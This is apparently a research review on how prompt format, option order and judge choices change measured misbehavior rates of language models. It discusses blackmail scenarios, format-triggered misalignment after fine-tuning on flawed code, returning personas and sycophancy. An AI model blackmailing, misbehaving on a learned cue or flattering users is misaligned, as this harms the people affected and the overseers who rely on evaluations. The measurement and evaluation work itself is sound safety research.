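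That is less reassuring for a rare behavior, because an error too small to matter for predicting text can almost triple a misbehavior rate. If a model gives blackmail a 5.8% probability when the ideal prediction is 2%, its average loss is only about 0.025 bits per prediction higher than the ideal.

Training can also teach a model when order matters. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) fine-tuned models on psychology experiments and then shuffled the earlier trials 50 times. The predictions barely changed on a task with independent trials but changed considerably, as they should, on a task in which each offer depended on the participant's last answer.

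### How training text turns a format into a cue

The most direct evidence from base models concerns the first words of the answer rather than the layout of the prompt. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) fixed the first two tokens of Olmo-3-7B's answers and had the model generate the rest. When an answer began with a period, a blank line and "Okay", accuracy on a set of math problems rose from 42% to 78%. "Okay" contains no mathematics or instruction, but it opens 83% of the synthetic reasoning examples in the last part of Olmo's training data, and those examples work through a problem at length and check the result.

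Wang and colleagues then edited that data and retrained the model from an earlier checkpoint. After they replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout, starting an answer with "Chicken" gave 37.2% accuracy, up from 2.4% without the edit. In another version, they also put "Okay," where short question-and-answer documents had said "Question:". That model responded to an opening "Okay" by writing a new question, and its accuracy fell to 0.2%. These experiments show that an arbitrary piece of text can become a cue to a kind of document, and that the training data determines which kind.

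The researchers also compared the model's internal states with those that real training documents produce. The opening "Okay" moved the states toward reasoning examples, "To" toward expository mathematics, and "Answer" toward short question-and-answer text. These results fit the account well, but a smaller test on harmful requests fits it less well. In that test, two openings with the same word but different punctuation and spacing led to very different rates of harmful responses, even though both moved the states toward reasoning examples. Either the comparison was too coarse to detect the relevant difference between documents, or something other than document type caused the difference in rates.

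Post-training data also creates cues. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) studied Tülu3, a post-trained model whose developers released its training data. That data includes exercises in extracting facts from a passage, with headings such as "Context:" and very short answers. When the researchers put 1,500 logic questions into the same style, Tülu3 wrote 70% fewer tokens on average, often answering in one word, and its accuracy fell by 14%. The comparison model, Qwen2-7B, barely changed. Tülu3's response to the format was undesirable even though it reflected a real pattern in the training data.

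### Conditional misalignment

Such cues can also control misbehavior. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of ordinary helpful conversations and code with hidden security flaws. They then asked eight questions unrelated to code, such as how to make money quickly, and sampled 100 answers to each. With no special prompt, fewer than 0.4% of answers were misaligned, even when flawed code made up 90% of the training mixture. When a system message told the model to fill in a template and write its answer as a Python string, the rate was 22.3% for the model trained on 20% flawed code and 25.0% for the model trained on 90%.

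In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o first on flawed code alone and then on 10,000 examples of good behavior. The misbehavior rate under the coding-style message fell to 0.41%, still higher than the rate without that message. They suggest that fine-tuning both changes the model's behavior in general and ties new behavior to features of the training context. Later training on good examples can remove most of the general change but leave some of the tied behavior.

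The Python template plays the same role here as the screenplay in the worked example. But this is an association learned by a fine-tuned assistant, not a result about base models. The researchers deliberately supplied the bad examples, and the two prompts are not equivalent formats because the coding-style message asks for a different form of answer. A cue can also trigger behavior that contradicts its literal meaning. GPT-4.1 learned an unwanted persona from examples with a system message about adopting an unexpected character, and a message telling it *never* to adopt one could bring the persona back.

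### Results that the account does not predict well

Lu and colleagues found that good example orders do not transfer between sizes of GPT-3, and Sclar and colleagues found no formatting feature with a consistent effect. These findings suggest that layout does not matter only as evidence about the document. If it did, models that had learned from similar text should react to it in similar ways.

The account can partly explain the effects of single features. Capitals alone do not make a screenplay, so what they indicate may depend on the rest of the page. Wang and colleagues found that the effect of a cue can depend on its position. Inserting "Okay" at the start of the first or second paragraph of an answer raised accuracy from 38% to about 70%, while inserting it in later paragraphs lowered accuracy to between 23% and 30%.

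This answer does not explain the failure to transfer, because a complete format should indicate much the same thing to two models from one family. Different training data can explain why Wang and colleagues found no effective opening for Llama-3.1-8B, but not why rankings differ between two sizes of GPT-3. Larger models may infer document types better than smaller ones, which could account for some of the difference but does not predict rankings as unrelated as those Lu and colleagues found.

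Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, offer an explanation that does not involve document types. They tested 11 models with up to 4 billion parameters, using 12 templates for the same questions. If $\mathbf{h}_0$ and $\mathbf{h}_1$ are a model's internal states for two equivalent prompts, then for small differences the log-probability of the next token $y$ changes by at most about

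$$|\Delta \log p(y)| \lesssim \lVert \nabla_{\mathbf{h}} \log p(y \mid \mathbf{h}_0) \rVert \cdot \lVert \mathbf{h}_1 - \mathbf{h}_0 \rVert .$$

How much a model's outputs differ between two equivalent prompts depends on how sensitive the output is to the internal state and how far apart the two internal states are. In an image classifier, the internal states for pictures of the same kind of object move closer together through much of the network. In Llama3.2-3B, the distance between the states for equivalent prompts grew from near 0 in the early layers to about 70 in the last ones. Liu and Chu conclude that language models do not group prompts by meaning, so nothing forces equivalent prompts to produce matching outputs.

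The bound allows the outputs to differ but does not require it. Liu and Chu scaled the image features to a common length but apparently did not scale the language model's states, so some of the growth may come from larger numbers in later layers. The separation also fits both explanations, because a model that uses layout as evidence has to keep different layouts apart. Their comparison of edits is more informative. In Qwen1.5-4B, typing errors moved the internal state furthest, followed by stray spaces, capitals and punctuation, and then by changes of wording. They attribute this to typing errors breaking words into unusual tokens, which would make the model sensitive for a reason unrelated to what the layout indicates about the document.

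### Informative and arbitrary effects

Some format effects are probably informative, meaning that the format changes the output by indicating a different kind of document, speaker or task. Others are probably arbitrary and come from accidents of tokenization, position or training. Averaging over formats removes much of an arbitrary effect, but when the effect is informative, it combines the misbehavior rates for different kinds of document into one number.

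An informative effect should keep its direction across models, scenarios and unrelated features of the layout. Here are invented changes in a misbehavior rate, in percentage points:

| Model and scenario | Screenplay to email headers | Colons to dashes |
|---|---|---|
| Model A, blackmail | −15 | +12 |
| Model A, leaking secrets | −11 | −14 |
| Model B, blackmail | −18 | −9 |
| Model B, leaking secrets | −12 | +11 |
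| Average | −14 | 0 |

The individual changes are similar in size in both columns, but only the move to email headers has a consistent direction. A researcher who tested one model on one scenario could not tell a consistent effect from an inconsistent one.

In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report a real case that passes much of this test. They gave Gemini 3.1 Pro eight pieces of harmful advice, either as earlier answers by the assistant or as documents to consult, and then asked unrelated questions. Misaligned answers were more common when the advice appeared as the assistant's answers than when it appeared as documents, by 30.0 points for finance advice and 31.6 points for extreme sports advice. On a new set of questions, the gap had the same direction in all four templates tested (Markdown, XML, JSONL and a transcript), and for finance it stayed between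 53.3 and 58.1 points. Question-and-answer labels had no effect when the prompt presented the pairs as bad examples or as someone else's case. The effect depended on whether the prompt presented the advice as behavior to continue. Several other models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, showed no gap, so even an informative effect may be missing from some models.

Models can share a bias, so a consistent effect across models does not prove that they are responding to evidence. *Does Every Instance Count Equally?* (2026) gave current models many items in one prompt and changed where the items with the majority label appeared. More than half of the models did worst when those items were in the middle. This fairly consistent effect looks more like a common weakness in reading long prompts than a response to evidence. A stronger test is to change what the format indicates and see whether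 the effect changes too, as Wang and colleagues did with "chicken". This requires retraining, so it is practical only for models with public training data.

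## Whether the effect carries over from accuracy to misbehavior

Almost all the spreads described so far are in accuracy. A format that lowers a model's score on a science test by 15 points might also change how often the model threatens an executive, but it won't necessarily. Misbehavior has no answer key, its rate is often close to zero, and a misbehaving response can be pages long.

### How misbehavior rates differ from accuracy scores

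Accuracy tests usually spread the correct answers over the available letters, so a bias toward "A" helps on some questions and hurts on others. In a misbehavior test, the bad answer may always be "yes" or always come second. A bias toward that answer then raises the measured misbehavior rate.

When there is no answer key, the rate also depends heavily on how the judge interprets its instructions. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, collected six post-trained models' responses to 400 harmful requests and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the same responses under 12 wordings of its instructions. DeepSeek V3's rate of harmful responses ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, while GPT-4.1's ranged only from 3.2% to 5.2%. Most of the variation came from requests for copyrighted text, where it is debatable whether a paraphrase does any harm. In the other six categories,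 the rate varied by at most 5.4 percentage points.

The choice of scorer can affect measured unsafe rates more than the choice of test. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026), unsafe rates had a median standard deviation of 15.5 points when the scorer changed, compared with 9.9 points when the whole set of prompts changed. Scorers with strict thresholds and explicit rubrics were more consistent. Studies of how format affects misbehavior should therefore use the same strict scorer throughout.

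Low rates raise a different problem, which is easiest to see in log-odds. The log-odds of a behavior with probability $p$ is

$$\log \frac{p}{1-p},$$

and a format that favors one answer over another by a fixed factor shifts this quantity by a fixed amount. A shift of one unit multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The same shift has very different effects on different rates:

| Original rate | Rate after a shift of one unit | Change in points | New rate divided by old |
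|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 73.1% | 23.1 | 1.5 |
| 10% | 23.2% | 13.2 | 2.3 |
| 2% | 5.3% | 3.3 | 2.6 |
| 0.1% | 0.27% | 0.17 | 2.7 |

A shift of this size is realistic, at least in small base models, since shuffling the demonstrations had a larger effect on half of Gao and Gao's prompts. To have an 80% chance of detecting the shift, a researcher would need about 65 responses per format on a test where the model is right half the time, and about 500 per format for a behavior with a 2% rate. A format could therefore more than double the rate of a rare behavior without anyone noticing.

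Measuring changes in percentage points also makes well-behaved models look steadier than they are. In Zhang's experiment, DeepSeek V3's rate changed nearly 12 times as much as GPT-4.1's in percentage points, but less than three times as much in log-odds.

The length of a response could increase or reduce the effect of format. Suppose that blackmail takes four steps, such as noticing the affair, connecting it to the replacement, deciding to use it and writing the threat. If the model has an 80% chance of taking each step, it completes all four 41% of the time. A format that lowers each chance to 70% cuts the rate to 24%. But a base model also conditions on its own output, so after two pages of careful office prose, the layout of the original emails may have little influence on what comes next.

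### Two-option scenarios on base models

The main evidence on base models comes from Tice and colleagues, who gave models 4,174 scenarios with two options each. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' specification or to the model's own goals. The models have 6.9 billion parameters and differ only in what their training text contains about AI.

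Each of the four layouts is used with both option orders and ends with "Answer:" and an open bracket, so the natural next token is A or B. Two layouts list the actions and then ask for a letter, one with the heading "Options:" and one without. The other two ask for the letter first. These changes are about as small as those Sclar and colleagues made.

Tice and colleagues averaged over the prompts because results from base models are known to depend heavily on the prompt. They also found that some prompts made a model favor the first or the second option regardless of its content. They chose prompts that kept this order bias low. With most of the chosen prompts, the base models picked the first option between 40% and 60% of the time.

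These are the results for five of the base models on the larger set of questions. The last column is an estimate from the published standard errors:

| Training text | Misaligned choices | Standard error | Standard deviation between prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 44.7% | 2 points | 4 to 7 points |
| With text about AI removed | 30.9% | 1 point | 1 to 4 points |
| With added documents about misaligned AI | 50.8% | 1 point | 1 to 4 points |
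| With added documents about well-behaved AI | 9.2% | 1 point | 1 to 4 points |
| With text about AI removed and the well-behaved documents added | 4.2% | 1 point | 1 to 4 points |

The standard error of an average over eight prompts is the standard deviation between the prompts divided by $\sqrt{8}$. For the first model,

$$s = 2 \times \sqrt{8} \approx 5.7 \text{ points},$$

and the range in the table allows for rounding in the published figure. If the eight rates follow a bell curve, the highest and lowest would typically be about 16 points apart. Each rate rests on 2,671 questions, so chance explains little of this. Small changes to a prompt can therefore move a base model's rate of misaligned choices by roughly as much as they move accuracy.

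This estimate could overstate or understate the effect of layout. It mixes the effects of layout and option order, so layout alone may matter less. But Tice and colleagues had already discarded prompts with a strong order bias and given their models practice with multiple-choice questions. A researcher who picked eight formats without these precautions might see more variation.

The last two rows also show why comparing models in percentage points can mislead. A standard deviation of about 3 points is small relative to a rate of 45%, but it is about a third of a 9.2% rate and two-thirds of a 4.2% rate. Measured in log-odds, the better-behaved models are at least as sensitive to the prompt, as far as one can tell from the rounded figures.

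Order bias still pulls measured rates toward 50% after averaging over both option orders. A model that always picked the first option, for example, would choose the misaligned action in half of the prompts. Suppose that position decides a fifth of a model's answers, so that it would pick the first option 60% of the time if it had no other preference. If its misbehavior rate on the remaining questions is 43%, its overall rate is about 44%, which is a harmless error. If its rate on the remaining questions is 4%, its overall rate is about 13%. Two-option tests can therefore be fairly accurate for a model that often misbehaves but greatly overstate the rate for one that rarely does.

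A result from the last stage of training suggests that familiarity with the format affects the misalignment rate too. The model trained throughout on documents about misaligned AI became substantially less misaligned in the first 2,000 steps of this stage (about 8 billion tokens), even though the share of those documents stayed the same. Tice and colleagues have no clear explanation. The multiple-choice questions entered the training data at this stage, so the model may have been learning how to answer the test. If so, part of its earlier misalignment rate came from unfamiliarity with the format.

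Tice and colleagues also tested post-trained models on four slightly different layouts, again in both orders. One of their own models, trained on text about well-behaved AI only in the last stage of base training, chose the misaligned action 20.2% of the time when told that it was an AI assistant. Its standard error implies a standard deviation of about 9 points between prompts. OLMo-3 7B, a stronger open model of about the same size, had a rate of 13.6% and a standard deviation of under 1 point, so size can't explain why its rate varied less. One of the four layouts also asks the model to choose the option that best fits its preferences, which is arguably a different question, so not all of the 9 points come from layout.

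### Option labels in questionnaires and moral dilemmas

For years, researchers have given language models surveys and personality tests, which have no right answers either. The results show how strongly labels and option order can affect a model's answer when it has no fact to recall.

In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) asked 43 base and post-trained models 25 questions from a US census survey. They defined a model's A-bias as the probability that it chooses the option labeled "A", averaged over all orders of the options, minus the probability expected if it chose evenly among them. Every model had a substantial A-bias, and it was strongest in models with a few billion parameters or fewer. Reversing the options for a question about a person's sex could make GPT-2 appear to represent a population with far too many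 women or far too many men.

When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues averaged the answers over all orders, the base models split almost evenly on every question, including whether the person had given birth in the past year, to which most people say no. On a two-option misbehavior test, a model whose answers don't depend on the content will likewise score about 50%. Two of Tice and colleagues' base models scored 44.7% and 50.8%, so their rates alone do not show that the content of the two actions affected their answers. The content must have affected the answers of the model that scored 9.2%.

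Psychologists have a standard way to separate a preference for an answer from a preference for what it means. A personality test might include both "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool". An anxious person agrees with the first and disagrees with the second, whereas a person who agrees with everything agrees with both. If $F$ is the average answer to statements of the first kind, $R$ is the average for the second kind and $m$ is the middle of the scale, then

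$$\text{trait} = m + \frac{F - R}{2}, \qquad \text{bias} = \frac{F + R}{2} - m .$$

On a scale from 1 to 5, a model that averages 4 on both kinds of statement has a trait score of 3, the middle of the scale, and a bias of 1. If the test used only the first kind, the same model would look anxious.

*Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (Meyer, Garcia and Wulff, 2026) applied this method to 56 post-trained models and about 21,000 people, using a 300-item personality test. Response bias accounted for 81% to 90% of the variation between models and 9% to 16% of the variation between people. Five models gave the same number for every statement. Among the open models, which had up to 70 billion parameters, bias fell only slightly with size. The ten proprietary models were less biased, but still more biased than an average person once Meyer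 and colleagues allowed for random noise in people's answers.

A misbehavior test that offers the bad action equally often as A and as B uses the same safeguard. But the figures of 81% to 90% from Meyer and colleagues describe differences between models, which may simply have similar personalities. They are not the share of any one model's answers that bias determines.

A study of moral dilemmas varied the format more directly. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, used scenarios in which a self-driving car's brakes fail and the model must choose whom to save. They first reran an earlier study and found that its options were unbalanced. The option that spared older people came first about three-quarters of the time, so a model with a slight preference for "Case 1" would seem to value the old over the young. They then balanced the options and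 changed the prompt in small ways. The table gives the share of answers that changed:

| Model | "Case 1" and "Case 2" become "(A)" and "(B)" | Double bars separate the sections | The two scenarios swap places |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B-chat | 53% | 25% | 52% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 38% | 12% | 78% |
| LLaMA3-8B-Instruct | 36% | 28% | 43% |
| LLaMA3.1-70B-Instruct | 20% | 11% | 19% |

The models sampled their answers, so some would have changed on a rerun of the same prompt, and the table does not subtract these changes. Even so, changing the label words consistently had a larger effect than changing the separator, and the largest model was the steadiest in most of the tests. Lin's *From Prompts to Constructs* (2027) concludes from the study that moral reasoning in these models was as sensitive to punctuation as to ethical principles. That is too strong for LLaMA3.1-70B, which kept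 89% of its answers when only the separators changed. Oh and Demberg also found that the models were accurate across prompt variations when one option was clearly better, so much of the instability comes from the difficulty of the dilemmas.

Lin argues more broadly that a score measures a trait only if the trait exists in the model and changes in the trait cause changes in the score. Writing a threatening email is itself misbehavior, so it counts without this argument. Choosing the letter B matters only if models that choose B are also more likely to carry out the action B describes, which researchers have to show separately.

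Larger models appear steadier when they judge everyday conflicts. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tested four of them, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on 2,939 posts from an online forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Small edits, such as removing a sentence or adding an irrelevant one, changed 7.5% of the verdicts. This is mostly noise, since the models' verdicts varied on 4% to 13% of posts even when nothing was changed. Retelling the story from another point of view changed 24.3% of the verdicts.

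Changes to the instructions had the largest effect. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva asked for the explanation before the verdict, moved the instructions to the system message, or removed them and let the model respond freely. Verdicts from the structured versions agreed only 67.6% of the time. This figure combines the effect of moving the instructions, which is close to a pure formatting change, with the effect of asking for an explanation first, which gives the model a chance to reason. The sample for this test also contained equal numbers of each kind of verdict, so it included many ambiguous cases. In the main test, models changed their verdicts most often on posts where their verdicts were already inconsistent, as expected from the log-odds table.

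Post-training does not clearly solve the problem. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that current post-trained models, including reasoning models, still lean strongly toward particular answers on yes-or-no questions. It also describes earlier work on 2,578 pairs of survey questions, in which Tjuatja and colleagues found that training on human preferences made models less sensitive to wordings known to bias people, but more sensitive to changes that people ignore, such as typos.

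### Varied prompts and written responses

Most misbehavior tests grade what a model writes, although answer letters and fixed verdicts are easier to count. A small experiment from mid-2026 varied the prompts for three behaviors graded this way: dishonesty, attempts at persuasion, and sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. It covered 14 models with a wide range of abilities. GPT-4o-mini rewrote each prompt in 26 ways, from typos and formatting changes to changes in tone and framing, and judge models scored the responses.

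Bigger changes to the prompt did not have bigger effects, and stronger models were not more consistent, although the researchers had expected both. A change that raised one model's score often lowered another's, and effects on one behavior did not carry over to the others.

The experiment was too small to rule out either pattern, though. It used two original prompts for dishonesty, two for persuasion and three for sycophancy, with four responses to each variation. The dishonesty and persuasion tests therefore had only eight yes-or-no verdicts per model and variation. If the true rate is 50%, a rate measured from eight verdicts has a standard error of about 18 percentage points, which would hide most of the format effects in this field. Many models also scored close to 0 or 1 on the original prompts, so their scores could move far in only one direction.

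To check whether changing the prompt had any effect, the researchers compared the changes caused by new prompts with the changes when they repeated the original. For sycophancy, nearly every model changed more when the prompt changed. Most models also did so in the other two tests, but less clearly. Small changes were easier to detect for sycophancy because the judge scored it on a continuous scale and the test had an extra original prompt, so the clearer result does not necessarily mean that sycophancy is more sensitive to prompts than dishonesty.

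Presenting the request as hypothetical had the most consistent single effect, raising sycophancy scores, mainly in weaker models. But a hypothetical question is a different request, and a model may have good reason to go along with a premise the user has asked it to imagine. The experiment is therefore evidence that rewording can change alignment scores, but it provides little evidence about the effects of punctuation and spacing.

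### Changes of meaning are not format effects

A much larger change in a misbehavior rate came from three lines of text. Researchers reran Anthropic's blackmail scenario on small and medium-sized post-trained models, with 100 responses per condition. In one condition they added a passage to the system prompt that told the model to use all available information, including personal information about stakeholders, and that all strategies were acceptable. In another they added an instruction not to jeopardize human safety. These are the blackmail rates:

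| Model | Safety instruction | Original prompt | Permissive passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 8% | 18% | 68% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15% | 28% | 61% |

The permissive passage shifted the log-odds by 2.3 units for Ministral and 1.4 for Gemma. A human employee who received the passage would also conclude that the rules had changed, so the shift is not a formatting effect and does not prove that misbehavior rates are fragile.

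In Tice and colleagues' test of the post-trained Llama-2 7B, the role description in the system prompt affected the rate of misaligned choices far more than the layout of the question did. The model chose the misaligned action 44.1% of the time without a description of its role, and 18.8% of the time when the system prompt called it a helpful, honest and harmless AI assistant. The standard deviation between the eight prompts was only about 2 points without the description and less than 1 with it.

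The blackmail reruns also suggest which models might be most sensitive to format. A keyword search found that Ministral mentioned using the affair as leverage in 99 of 100 responses to the original prompt, but it blackmailed in only 18. Because it considers blackmail so often and usually declines, a small change in format may be enough to make it blackmail more often. Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, considered leverage in 56% of its responses to the permissive prompt and blackmailed once. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 never blackmailed, even when explicitly permitted to, so a different separator probably wouldn't change their behavior in this scenario.

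### Long scenarios on base models

No published study appears to have measured how a base model's misbehavior rate varies across equivalent formats of a long agentic scenario. Tice and colleagues used short two-option questions, and they note that their models lack the long-context reasoning and tool use that a more realistic test would require. The blackmail reruns used long scenarios, but they tested post-trained models and changed the instructions rather than the layout.

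The existing results give only a rough idea of what such a study would find. Suppose a base model blackmails in 18% of runs in a typical format. For Tice and colleagues' model trained on ordinary web text, the variation between prompts corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.23 in log-odds. If long scenarios behave the same way, most formats would give rates between 15% and 22%. If changing the format has as large an effect as shuffling demonstrations had in Gao and Gao's experiment, rates of 7% and 37% would both be unsurprising. The smaller estimate of variation comes from a test that resembles the blackmail scenario in subject but not in length, and from prompts that Tice and colleagues chose partly for their stability. The larger estimate comes from a simple sorting task. Neither test is similar enough to an agent writing emails to show which range is more likely.

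## What a single base-model misbehavior rate can and cannot show

Suppose that a researcher runs the blackmail scenario on a base model in one layout, and 20 of the 100 responses contain blackmail. Someone could cite that result as evidence that the model can produce blackmail in this scenario, or that it does so about 20% of the time. If the post-trained version blackmails in 5% of runs, someone could also cite the pair of results as evidence that post-training made blackmail less common. These claims need different amounts of support:

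| Claim | What one format can show | What else the claim needs |
|---|---|---|
| The model can produce blackmail | That it can, if the responses are genuine | A person to read the responses |
| It blackmails about 20% of the time | The rate in that format | A stated set of formats and a sample from the set |
| Post-training reduced blackmail | Very little | Both models in the same formats |

### Whether the behavior can occur

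One genuine case is enough to show that a base model can write a threat, even if it does so when dashes separate the emails and never when blank lines do. The main risk is a mistake by the judge. A judge that wrongly flags 2% of harmless responses would produce a 2% rate for a model that never blackmails, so a person should read the flagged responses.

Finding no cases shows much less. If none of 100 responses contain blackmail, the true rate in that format is probably below 3%, but it could be higher in another format. Dubiński and colleagues report a misleading zero, although their example involves a change of topic rather than format. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

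The claim that a base model can produce blackmail is also modest, since a model trained on thousands of thrillers should be able to continue one. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) distinguishes capability, the ability to do something, from propensity, a tendency to attempt it. A few threats in one prompt layout are better evidence of capability than of propensity.

Summerfield and colleagues compare research on AI scheming with 1970s attempts to teach apes sign language. The psychologist Herb Terrace studied recordings of a chimpanzee called Nim and found that the trainers had unconsciously prompted the signs they hoped to see. A misbehavior test has a similar problem if its designers revise the prompt until the model misbehaves, as Anthropic did with the blackmail scenario. The final prompt shows that the model can misbehave, but the measured rate partly reflects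 the designers' search for a prompt that produces misbehavior.

Summerfield and colleagues recommend control conditions, which here could mean running the same layout without the threat to replace Alex. If 20% of responses still contain blackmail, the threat is not causing it.

### How common the behavior is

In an invented example, a researcher writes one scenario in eight equivalent formats, samples a base model 100 times in each, and finds blackmail rates of 2, 5, 9, 12, 20, 31, 38 and 43%. The mean is 20%, the spread is 41 points and the standard deviation is 15.6 points.

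A researcher who had tried only the fifth format would also have reported 20%, with a 95% interval of about 12 to 28%. That interval describes what another 100 samples in the same format might show. Of the other seven formats' rates, one is at the edge of the interval (12%) and six are outside it. If the researcher had picked any of these seven formats instead, the interval would not have included the 20% average.

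An interval for the average over formats has to treat the eight rates as eight observations:

$$20 \pm 2.36 \times \frac{15.6}{\sqrt{8}} \approx 20 \pm 13 .$$

This gives about 7 to 33%. The multiplier is 2.36 instead of the usual 1.96 because eight observations give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. The calculation assumes the researcher drew the formats at random from a wider set.

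Taking more samples in one format does not show how the rate varies across formats. With 10,000 samples in the fifth format, the sampling error falls from 4 points to 0.4, and the interval narrows to about 19 to 21%. The rates in the other formats still range from 2% to 43%.

The two kinds of error can be separated. In a format with true rate $r$ and $n$ samples, chance alone gives the measured rate a variance of $r(1-r)/n$. Averaged over the eight formats, this is about 14 squared percentage points. The observed variance is the square of 15.6, or 244, so

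$$\underbrace{244}_{\text{observed}} \approx \underbrace{230}_{\text{between formats}} + \underbrace{14}_{\text{sampling}} .$$

The between-format variance of 230 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 15.2 points. Subtracting the sampling variance makes little difference here, but with only 10 samples per format, the sampling variance would be about 140, and much of the apparent format effect could be noise. *Brittlebench* (2026) splits benchmark scores in a similar way and treats its estimate for prompts as an upper bound.

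Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, shows how larger samples can make the usual 95% intervals less reliable. He used judge models to compare pairs of chatbot answers and calculated the intervals from one judge with one wording of its instructions. The intervals contained the average over all judges and wordings about as often as they should with 100 comparisons, but only 78% of the time with 2,000, because they had narrowed around the result for one setup.

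The same problem affects tests of agents. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, the published intervals reflect only reruns of the same tasks, and they did not overlap for 4 of 16 neighboring pairs of models. When Messing added the variation between tasks and between harnesses (the software that gives an agent its instructions and tools), the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

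### Which formats the rate describes

The interval also depends on what the researcher wants to estimate. NIST's *New Report*, published by the US standards agency in February 2026, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The same distinction applies to formats. If only the eight formats in the example matter, the choice of formats adds no uncertainty, and the interval for their average is about 17 to 23%. The interval for the wider set they were drawn from is 7 to 33%. Both intervals are correct, but a reader needs to know which one a paper reports.

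The result can depend heavily on what is included in the wider set. Messing tested models on MMLU with four prompt wordings and found average accuracies between 83.9% and 85.3%. Prompt-related differences accounted for 2.7% of the variance in the estimated score. A fifth wording, which he excluded, did not tell the model to answer with a letter, and many answers were cut off as a result. Including it and marking those answers wrong would have raised the share to 70%.

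Excluding that wording was reasonable because it asked for a different form of answer. Choosing which formats to average together is harder for a base model, since screenplays and email archives may need separate averages. Others can check a rate of "about 20%" only if the formats are specified, as in "about 20% across email archives with common separators." Even then, the average gives every format equal weight, so it does not predict how often the model would blackmail anyone in real use.

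Selecting a format by its result causes a larger error. If rates follow a bell curve, a researcher who tries eight formats and reports only the highest rate will overstate the mean by about 1.42 standard deviations on average, or 22 points in this example. The highest rate here is 23 points above the mean.

Testing a set of formats does not cover every source of error either. On a safety benchmark, Messing found that differences between three judge models accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the estimated score, while the wording of the judges' instructions accounted for less than 0.5%. This suggests that an interval of 7 to 33% from a single judge is still too narrow. Because the tested models' responses were fixed, the small effect of wording does not show how those models would have responded to another prompt layout.

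### Whether post-training changed the rate

The usual comparison gives the base model plain text and the post-trained model its chat template. This changes both the model's weights and the format. If $r_B$ and $r_P$ are the rates for the base and post-trained models, the measured difference has two parts:

$$r_P(\text{chat}) - r_B(\text{plain}) = \underbrace{r_P(\text{plain}) - r_B(\text{plain})}_{\text{change of weights}} + \underbrace{r_P(\text{chat}) - r_P(\text{plain})}_{\text{change of format}} .$$

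Maczan (2026), in *As a Language Model*, measured both parts for eight pairs of open models with up to 9 billion parameters. The prompts invited the models to talk about themselves, and a judge recorded whether each response contained a disclaimer such as "I'm just an AI" or a claim to experience such as "I feel". These are the average rates:

| | Base, plain text | Post-trained, plain text | Post-trained, chat template |
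|---|---|---|---|
| Disclaimers | 12% | 36% | 53% |
| Claims to experience | 5.5% | 15% | 1% |

Comparing base models in plain text with post-trained models in the chat template, as is usual, would suggest that post-training reduced claims to experience by 4.5 points. But in plain text, the post-trained models made such claims 9.5 points more often than the base models, and the template then lowered their rate by 14 points, so the sign of the difference depends on the format. Part of the increase in plain text may come from the post-trained models talking about themselves more. Claims to experience are not misbehavior, but a difference in misbehavior rates could reverse in the same way.

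In other comparisons, the format changes the size of the gap between models but not its direction. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* tested whether the base or the aligned model in each pair better predicted people's choices in games. Base models won by 9.7 to 1 when each model had its usual format, by 5.0 to 1 when both had plain text, and by 5.3 to 1 when both had the chat template. *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (2026) compared Qwen2.5 models on plain text and again with a chat template. The post-trained models matched a reference ranking better in both formats, but the template greatly increased the margin for two of them.

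Tice and colleagues' prompts for base models said that the model was an artificial intelligence and ended with a cue for the answer letter. Their prompts for post-trained models did neither. Their model trained on documents about well-behaved AI made misaligned choices 9.2% of the time before post-training and 13.2% after, and some of that increase could come from the change in prompts. This problem does not affect their comparisons among base models, which all received the same prompts.

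### What matched formats fix and what they miss

A better test gives both models the same plain-text formats and takes the difference within each one. Here are the eight invented base-model rates with equally invented rates for a post-trained version:

| Format | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, % | 2 | 5 | 9 | 12 | 20 | 31 | 38 | 43 | 20 |
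| Post-trained model, % | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 9 | 15 | 20 | 24 | 10 |
| Difference, points | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 11 | 16 | 18 | 19 | 10 |

If the researcher ignores the pairing, the 95% interval for the 10-point difference is about −4 to 24 points, too wide to show whether post-training had any effect. Using the pairing narrows the interval to about 4 to 16 points, because the differences within formats vary much less than the rates do.

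Pairing narrows the interval here because the same formats produce high rates in both models. That may not be true of real formats. Sclar and colleagues found that good formats carried over poorly even from Falcon-7B to its instruction-trained version. If format affects two models in unrelated ways, pairing does not narrow the interval, but it still prevents a difference in formats from being mistaken for an effect of training.

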